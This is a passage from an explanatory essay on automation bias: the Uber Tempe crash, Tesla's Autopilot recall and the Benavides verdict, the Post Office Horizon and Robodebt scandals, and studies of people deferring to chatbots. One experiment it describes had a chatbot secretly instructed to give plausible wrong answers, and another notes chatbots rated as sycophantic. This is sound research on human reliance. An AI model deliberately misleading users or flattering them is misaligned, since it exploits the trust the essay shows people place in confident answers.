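Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017, which allowed it to run more cars. Before then, one operator watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Afterward, a single operator did both jobs, using a tablet. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

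A camera in the car pointed at the operator, but managers seldom checked the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers. Uber had still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.

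When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Its engineers had resolved the technical conflict with the braking system by moving Uber's radars to another frequency, but Uber had tested on public roads before they did so.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency, as well as Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and only the operator faced criminal charges. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

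### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish argues that the human in an automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The person takes the blame for a system they could barely control, while the company that built it avoids responsibility.

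It is hard to dispute that a driver who watches a video is at fault, whatever the system's design. The operator's training covered the rule against phones, and she put hers in the console before the drive began. She had working brakes and enough time to use them. "Barely control" poorly describes her situation, at least until the last second or so.

The NTSB is a little generous to her in calling her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She set up the phone before the trip, so nothing the car did during it can have led her to do that. Her 73 earlier runs on the same route may have led her to, if she learned from them that nothing would happen.

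But the "whatever the design" part of the reply is wrong, because one person's fault does not cancel anyone else's. By the month before the crash, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it could expect others to look away. Yet it was testing without the second operator and the emergency brakes that might have compensated for an inattentive operator. If the operator had left her phone at home and been daydreaming instead, she would deserve much less blame, but the car would have behaved the same way.

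Elish's idea applies better to the Volvo drivers who crashed while looking ahead with their hands on the wheel. On a public road, a court might well hold such a driver responsible for failing to brake. Yet these drivers would have passed any check that a monitoring system could make, and they crashed because they misunderstood what the car would do.

### Tesla's recall

Uber's operator was an employee with three weeks' training. Tesla's customers do the same job without that training, and in far greater numbers.

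The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2023) said it was investigating the methods used to "monitor, assist, and enforce" the driver's engagement. The agency reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024).

IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* breaks down 467 of the crashes. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

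After examining the 211 frontal crashes, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was wrong for a product that drivers could use so freely, and that drivers expected more of the car than it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes. The counts show that many drivers who had time to act did not. Determining whether Teslas on Autopilot crash more often than other cars would also require the distances driven.

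Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 through a software update. According to Teslarati, the update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended drivers from the automatic steering if they repeatedly failed those checks. Tesla conceded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". By calling the problem "misuse", Tesla still faulted the driver, but the recall made Tesla responsible for preventing that misuse.

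NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99%, had the update by January 2026. The figure counts updated cars, and their drivers may be no more attentive than before. NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 to find out whether the remedy was adequate. It noted that one of the changes, a simpler way of switching Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could turn that option on and off themselves, even while driving.

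### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Tesla owed about $243 million, of which about $43 million was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages. The jury held the driver mostly responsible, which is roughly how the NTSB had divided the causes in Tempe, but this time the company had to pay.

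Tesla has appealed. After the verdict, it said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In November 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla and says the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

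Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety, as Curley (2026) describes in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. Drivers in the Volvo experiment overestimated their car even after a class on its limits, so a driver could form the same false belief without misleading advertising. That weakens the claim that Tesla's description of Autopilot caused McGee's mistake. But if good performance alone produces overconfidence, a manufacturer can expect it in its customers and has to design for it.

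The rules were also unsettled in late 2026. A Florida bill to restrict punitive damages against makers of driver assistance stalled in committee in March, though its sponsor can reintroduce it. NHTSA had turned to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which requires supervision despite its name. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the news agency Xinhua. The agency opened another investigation in June 2026, after a Model 3 drove into a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026).

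### Watching the driver

One way carmakers check on drivers is with a steering-wheel sensor that detects the slight force of a hand. The sensor can't tell whether the driver is looking at the road, and drivers learn to nudge the wheel whenever the car prompts them. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalled forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call, after which the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another found it hard to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot. Such attempts may have led to some of the 111 crashes in which drivers unintentionally turned off the automated steering.

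A camera that tracks the driver's gaze comes closer to measuring attention. In the Volvo experiment, nobody in the group that read the manual and got gaze reminders looked away for more than eight seconds, while 11 of the 30 drivers without reminders did. But a person in the back seat watched the video and decided when to send each reminder, and an automatic camera may be less accurate. Even a perfectly accurate camera could not detect that a driver looking at a garbage bag expects the car to steer around it.

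A lockout, such as the suspension of driver assistance in Tesla's recall, gives drivers a reason to take the other checks seriously. But it relies on those checks to detect inattention, so it will miss anyone who has learned to satisfy them without watching the road. It also takes effect only after repeated lapses, and then leaves an inattentive person to drive without help.

None of these methods corrects a driver's beliefs about the car. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, for instance by having the driver and the car share the steering throughout. A carmaker could also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes over only when a camera shows that the person has looked away. Sharing the steering or reversing the roles would give drivers something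 to do, but would also remove much of the convenience they paid for.

A carmaker that monitors drivers also presumes that they will probably look away, even though its manual makes them responsible for watching. Crawford could object, as he does to the faucet, that careful drivers have to put up with beeps meant for careless ones. But the suspicion is better founded in a car. All 30 Volvo drivers without reminders took their eyes off the road for more than two seconds, and a lapse can kill people who never agreed to the arrangement, as it did Herzberg and Benavides.

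A recording of the driver can also serve mainly to assign blame. Uber's camera could have shown managers whether the operator had looked at her phone on earlier trips, but they rarely watched the video. Investigators watched it after the crash and counted 23 downward glances in the last three minutes.

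## Post Office Horizon and Robodebt, where the computer's figures were presumed right

Many of the people who ran Britain's post offices had no independent record to check against Horizon, and courts convicted them because the accounting system showed more cash than they had in the drawer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, whose best defence was often payslips from years earlier. In both countries, deference to the figures was part of how institutions worked and did not depend on how much any one official trusted a computer.

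### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, a state-owned company, from 1999. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters run most branches. They recorded every sale, deposit and payment on Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

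A shortfall can come from theft, from a clerk handing over one banknote too many, or from a wrong figure in Horizon, and recounting the cash does not reveal which. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen failed to close while staff were recording the arrival of £8,000, and each extra press of Enter recorded another £8,000. Horizon eventually showed £32,000, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000 that had never existed.

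The Post Office's older standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error" or by their staff. In practice, the Post Office told them to make good any shortfall they could not explain. In March 2019, after subpostmasters had been paying for almost twenty years, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that the contract did not require them to cover every unexplained shortfall.

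Subpostmasters had difficulty disputing the figure because they had to sign off the accounts before the branch could start trading in the next period. Those who couldn't pay the shortfall could declare cash they didn't have, but that was false accounting, a crime even if a software error had caused the shortfall. Some pleaded guilty to it in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

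In England and Wales, the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that believed it had lost the money also investigated the suspects and decided whether to charge them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with Post Office support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

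Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £75,000. The judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money, but the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, subpostmasters had neither the computing knowledge nor the forensic accounting skills to find a fault in Horizon, and the judge in Misra's trial did not see the injustice. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

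The Post Office defended Horizon as robust, and most branches' accounts did balance on most days. But an investigator looking at an unexplained shortfall needed to know how many such shortfalls came from software, and a high overall accuracy rate doesn't show that. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. That is roughly 60 a year, and the Post Office had more than 11,000 branches. A lasting false shortfall in just one branch in 180 each year would have been enough to account for all of those convictions.

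### How the bugs and remote access came to light

Around the time of Misra's trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had corrupted the accounts of about 60 branches. The jury did not hear about the bug, although a note of the meeting included a warning that it could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures.

In July 2013, Second Sight, forensic accountants the Post Office had hired, reported that the Post Office had told them of two defects affecting 76 branches. That month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in its prosecutions had known of bugs and not disclosed them. The Post Office dismissed Second Sight in 2015. It went on to spend more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving in court that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post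 Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

Prosecutors' reasoning depended on the assumption that only the people in a branch could change its accounts, so an unexplained loss implicated them. In 2015, a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, told the BBC that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this, then conceded it during a lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters. In December 2019, Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely.

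### The presumption that a computer was working

English courts once required some proof that a computer was reliable. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document.

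In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", as the Law Gazette reports. One of its reasons was that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Horizon's errors were often neither, because its bugs could produce a plausible figure from correct entries.

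Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that evidence of even a possible fault is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A subpostmaster who wanted Fujitsu's error logs had to persuade a court that they were relevant, but the best evidence for that was in the logs themselves.

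Section 69 was a weak protection even while it was in force, so it might not have prevented the scandal. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working. Someone at the Post Office or Fujitsu could have given similar evidence about Horizon.

An earlier Post Office case also suggests that the section gave little protection. Patricia Owen used Capture, the accounting software that some branches had before Horizon. In 1998, two years before the repeal took effect, a court convicted her of stealing £6,000. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice, sent her case to the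 Court of Appeal in October 2025. Owen had died in 2003, and her family was still waiting for a decision in early 2026.

### Attempts to change the rule

Between January and April 2025, the government asked for views on the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs, and to exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Probable Futures, a group of academics, recommended making prosecutors prove that software evidence is reliable, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and less for regulated devices that follow fixed rules.

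Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law in early 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. A February amendment would have brought back section 69. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti instead proposed letting courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for subpostmasters, cited the minister's own comparison with France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to pass formal tests. He noted that criminal courts in both countries still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment after the minister indicated that she preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

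The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was cautious. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish, in every case involving a computer's output, that the computer worked. This is a fair objection to bringing back section 69, since almost every prosecution now involves a computer. It is much less persuasive against Chakrabarti's amendment, which would have allowed unchallenged evidence, although some defendants would probably have challenged evidence just to cause delay.

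The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, which is much narrower than abolishing the presumption. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect that October, omitted these changes and did not amend the part on hearsay. The presumption therefore remained in force even though the Horizon scandal had discredited it.

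### Quashed convictions, compensation and the inquiry

More than 100 subpostmasters won appeals one by one. In 2024, Parliament passed an act to overturn the remaining Horizon convictions together (about 900, according to Flinders). By early 2026, the Ministry of Justice had confirmed that 611 convictions were quashed under the act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered letters asking about their convictions. A lawyer for claimants said that fear and mistrust left many unable to deal with the letters.

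By 30 September 2026, the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with convictions will close to new claims in July 2027. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute, but it had paid nothing when a parliamentary committee reported in March 2026.

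Most of the people compensated were never convicted. According to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026), £1,026 million of the £1,666 million paid by that date was paid through the scheme for subpostmasters who suffered shortfalls. Counting only court cases therefore leaves out most of the harm, because thousands of people lost money or their businesses without a judge examining Horizon's figures.

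The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the effect on people as "disastrous". Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. According to The Independent, he concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for being needlessly adversarial over compensation.

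"Should have known" leaves open how much particular managers actually knew. The rest of the inquiry's report should cover that more fully, but in mid-2026 Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as unlikely. Police are waiting for the report before recommending charges.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

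Australia's welfare system based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a longer period. It then compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and draws benefits for the next 13. They correctly report no earnings while on benefits.

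| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$13,000 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 | A$13,000 |

The annual total is correct, but averaging has invented A$6,500 of income in the benefit period. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the person appears to have received A$200 too much each time:

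0.5 × (500 − 100) = 200

Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a false debt of A$2,600. Averaging also understates the person's earnings while they were working, but this does not cancel the error, because they received no benefit in those fortnights. The method works for someone whose pay never changes, but it is worst for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

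Horizon had bugs, whereas Robodebt's software did its arithmetic correctly. The error was treating an annual income of, say, A$13,000 divided by 26 as evidence of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

### Who had to disprove the debt

Once the system found a discrepancy, the recipient had to explain it. If they failed to, the government determined that they owed a debt, then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest compensation.

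A recipient who had lost old payslips, or whose former employer had closed, could therefore be treated as owing money because they could not prove otherwise. Someone who had moved house might never see the letter. The law required the government to establish that a debt existed before recovering it.

Before Robodebt, staff examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payroll records. They sometimes used averaging too, but usually after trying to find the real figures. When the process moved online in 2016, the department began sending about 20,000 letters a week, and nobody had to look at a typical case before its letter went out. The savings depended on this, because asking employers about each person would have restored most of the work that automation removed.

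The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. According to Beach's judgment, some people owed at least as much as the government had recovered from them, even when officials recalculated their debts without averaging. Averaging was still an unlawful way to establish those debts.

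### The warnings and the Royal Commission

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation.

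By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was needed. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the proposal's drafters had avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging and by falsely stating that income would be assessed as before. The Commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejected. The package of measures was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

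Recipients who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a decision would have bound it in other cases. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so they were little help to other recipients. In 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was unlawful, and the Department of Social Services left it as a draft. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

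The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Beach's judgment was similarly harsh, and blamed ministerial incompetence as well as officials. It also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

The government first settled the recipients' class action in 2021 for A$112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain members of the group. The Royal Commission then made public documents that allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the orders approving the 2021 settlement and approved a new settlement that provides up to A$475 million in further compensation and A$73.5 million for legal and administrative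 costs.

About 125,000 people had registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After the litigation funder receives A$35 million, about A$3,500 per person remains on average. Those who repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence for a larger award. Beach expected the last payments by July 2028. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

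Because the case settled, no court decided whether the officials had committed misfeasance. The documents do establish that the department's own lawyers warned it before the scheme began.

### How much deference explains

Automation bias does not explain concealment, because someone who hides a fault already knows that the system can be wrong.

The Post Office's early investigators are the most plausible examples of automation bias. Subpostmasters were reporting problems, investigators often found no trace of the missing money, and the investigators could have requested logs from Fujitsu. Treating the shortfall as theft without asking for those logs looks like a commission error. But an investigator who already suspected subpostmasters of stealing would not have needed much faith in Horizon to accuse them, and the Post Office gained financially whenever a subpostmaster paid a shortfall.

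Jurors, by contrast, could not check logs that nobody had shown them, so they were not biased under the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, which requires accessible contrary evidence. They reached a wrong verdict from incomplete evidence, under a legal rule that favoured the computer. Judges had little choice about applying that rule, although they could have ordered more disclosure.

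By 2013, the Post Office had a report from its own accountants and advice from its own barrister, so its resistance after that is hard to explain as trust in Horizon. Admitting the faults would have exposed it to appeals and compensation claims, and the £100 million legal fight is much better evidence of self-protection than of deference to the computer.

But the concealment worked partly because courts deferred to Horizon's figures. If prosecutors had needed to produce Horizon's error records before relying on its figures, hiding the bugs would have been harder. The government partly agrees. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's view that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, but could help defendants question the evidence against them.

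Deference to computers explains less of Robodebt than of Horizon. Ministers and senior officials chose the averaging rule, and the computer applied it as they intended. Even if they had all distrusted computers, they would still have had a savings target and could have told staff to average incomes by hand. Automation allowed them to apply the rule to 433,000 people.

The people who received the letters may have deferred more. Some probably assumed that a government computer with access to their tax records must be right, and paid. It is hard to say how many, because others paid out of fear or had the money taken from their benefits. The same uncertainty applies to subpostmasters who covered shortfalls from their savings, since the Post Office could end their contracts if they didn't pay.

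### What the institutions presumed

Both institutions treated the person as the likely source of any discrepancy, much as the faucet's designer assumes any user might leave the water running. The faucet only inconveniences careful users, but because of these presumptions people lost their savings and, in some cases, went to prison.

| | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption about the person | An unexplained shortfall was the subpostmaster's fault, and perhaps theft | A mismatch meant that the recipient had under-reported income |
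| Presumption about the system | Its accounts were correct unless someone showed a fault | An annual average was good enough evidence of fortnightly income |
| What could disprove the figure | Error logs and full transaction records | Payslips or payroll records |
| Who could get that evidence most easily | Fujitsu and the Post Office | The employer, and the government by asking the employer |

The subpostmasters fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than Uber's operator, who could have braked in time if she had been watching the road. A subpostmaster could count the cash as carefully as possible and still be responsible for a figure that someone at Fujitsu could change.

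Institutions have to presume some things, since a court that demanded proof about every till receipt would hear very few cases. But they can put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily check. Fujitsu could search its own logs, and the Australian government had legal powers to ask employers for records. In both cases the burden instead fell on the person with the least access to the evidence, who had to pay if they could not find it.

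## Chatbots and software agents whose work people approve

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can often check it in another browser tab, unlike the subpostmasters who doubted Horizon's figures but could not get the error logs. Those who don't check are usually put off by the effort.

Most older decision aids did one job, and people who used one every day could learn where it tended to fail. A chatbot answers questions about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a broken spreadsheet in the same confident tone, and its accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. People also tend to ask about things they don't know. A radiologist can look at a spot the AI has marked and form an opinion, but a tenant who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit usually can't judge the answer without doing the legal reading that the chatbot was meant to save.

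Sánchez thinks fluent, assured language plausibly worsens automation bias because it can make an answer sound more certain than is justified. However, Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Agents are AI systems that take actions themselves, such as editing files, running commands or sending email. Many ask the user to approve certain steps, which can mean a request every few minutes. The user is then much like the insurance clerk with forty claims to confirm, except that the requests keep coming all day.

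### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but it costs 5 cents. Anyone can check this in a few seconds by adding up the prices.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 359 people each worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on the screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. These 238 participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

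The third experiment, run online with 450 people, tested whether they would be more careful if given a reason. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out right after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| | First experiment | Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | Third experiment, bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 92.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
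| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 79.8% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved it when the available chatbot was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved it when the available chatbot was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows cover only the puzzles where people consulted the chatbot, and the last two also include those where they ignored it.

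Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five, but it probably didn't cause all of those mistakes. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, people with access to it solved about 14 fewer puzzles in every 100 than people without it, and they consulted it on about 53 of those 100. If the chatbot made no difference to the puzzles on which they didn't consult it, its wrong answers made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in about 27 of every 100 consultations. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

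The chatbot also helped on balance, although it was wrong about half the time. Participants who could use it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who couldn't. These puzzles favour the chatbot, though, because people do badly on them without help, so bad advice can spoil fewer correct answers.

Bonuses and feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%, without making them reject more right ones. But they improved people's unaided performance even more. Participants who received them solved 63.3% of the puzzles with the chatbot available and 64.2% without it, so the chatbot no longer helped them overall.

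Shaw and Nave introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An employer could copy the bonus fairly easily, but the feedback is harder to reproduce because someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy agreement isn't immediately told whether the answer was right. Seeing the chatbot fail may have produced most of the combined effect, as seeing failures did for Manzey's students.

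In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% and 74.6%).

### Whether surrender is a new phenomenon

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as with a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because people stop deliberating altogether instead of just making particular errors.

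However, Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, without measuring deliberation. A participant who worked on the puzzle for a minute, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. By this definition, participants across the three experiments surrendered in 73.2% of the consultations in which the chatbot gave a wrong answer. That is a reasonable measure of commission errors, but it doesn't establish how many people had stopped thinking.

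Shaw and Nave's wider theory is that AI is a third system of human thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that it influences today's decisions as much as the other two do. Seven puzzles with planted errors can't support a claim that broad. Shaw and Nave do accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

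People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* describes a similar result from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, who chose questions that an AI would probably get wrong. Without AI, people said they didn't know the answer nearly half the time. When they could ask the AI, most accepted its suggestion, and their confidence rose sharply while their accuracy did not. When someone is deciding whether to get a second opinion, failing to recognize that they don't know the answer may do more harm than the wrong answer itself.

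People don't defer to chatbots on everything. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all before deciding how to donate real money. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups. People may see less reason to defer on a donation, which depends on their values, than on a puzzle with one right answer. The experiment also suggests that users' stated trust in a chatbot is a poor predictor of what they will do.

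### Direct answers and later mistakes

Shaw and Nave's participants used their chatbot for only seven puzzles, but people use the same chatbot for months. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that tools that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than tools that supported people's own deliberation. When the tools later gave wrong guidance, the people who had come to rely on them were less able to spot even obvious errors.

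Spatola's article, written for policymakers, doesn't report the sample size or the size of either effect, so readers can't tell whether the finding is a slight tendency or a serious problem. The direction is plausible, because a person who has received forty good answers in a row has had no practice at spotting bad ones and has good reason to stop looking for them.

MIT Media Lab researchers also found that when people used AI to judge whether news was accurate, systems that asked guiding questions slowed them down at first but left them better at spotting false news on their own later (MIT School of Architecture and Planning, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*). Systems that gave the answer were more likely to make people rely on them.

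A developer who took this seriously would have to sell a slower product, one that asks users questions. Someone checking whether a shop is open on Sunday only wants the answer, and has no skill there worth protecting. Questions are much easier to justify for a caseworker who will have to catch the system's mistakes next year. Spatola is mainly concerned with offices like the caseworker's, where managers measure speed and set productivity targets. He argues that relying on the system becomes a rational response to such a workplace, so telling staff to be more critical will not achieve much by itself.

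### Doctors with flawed advice

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects experts from automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

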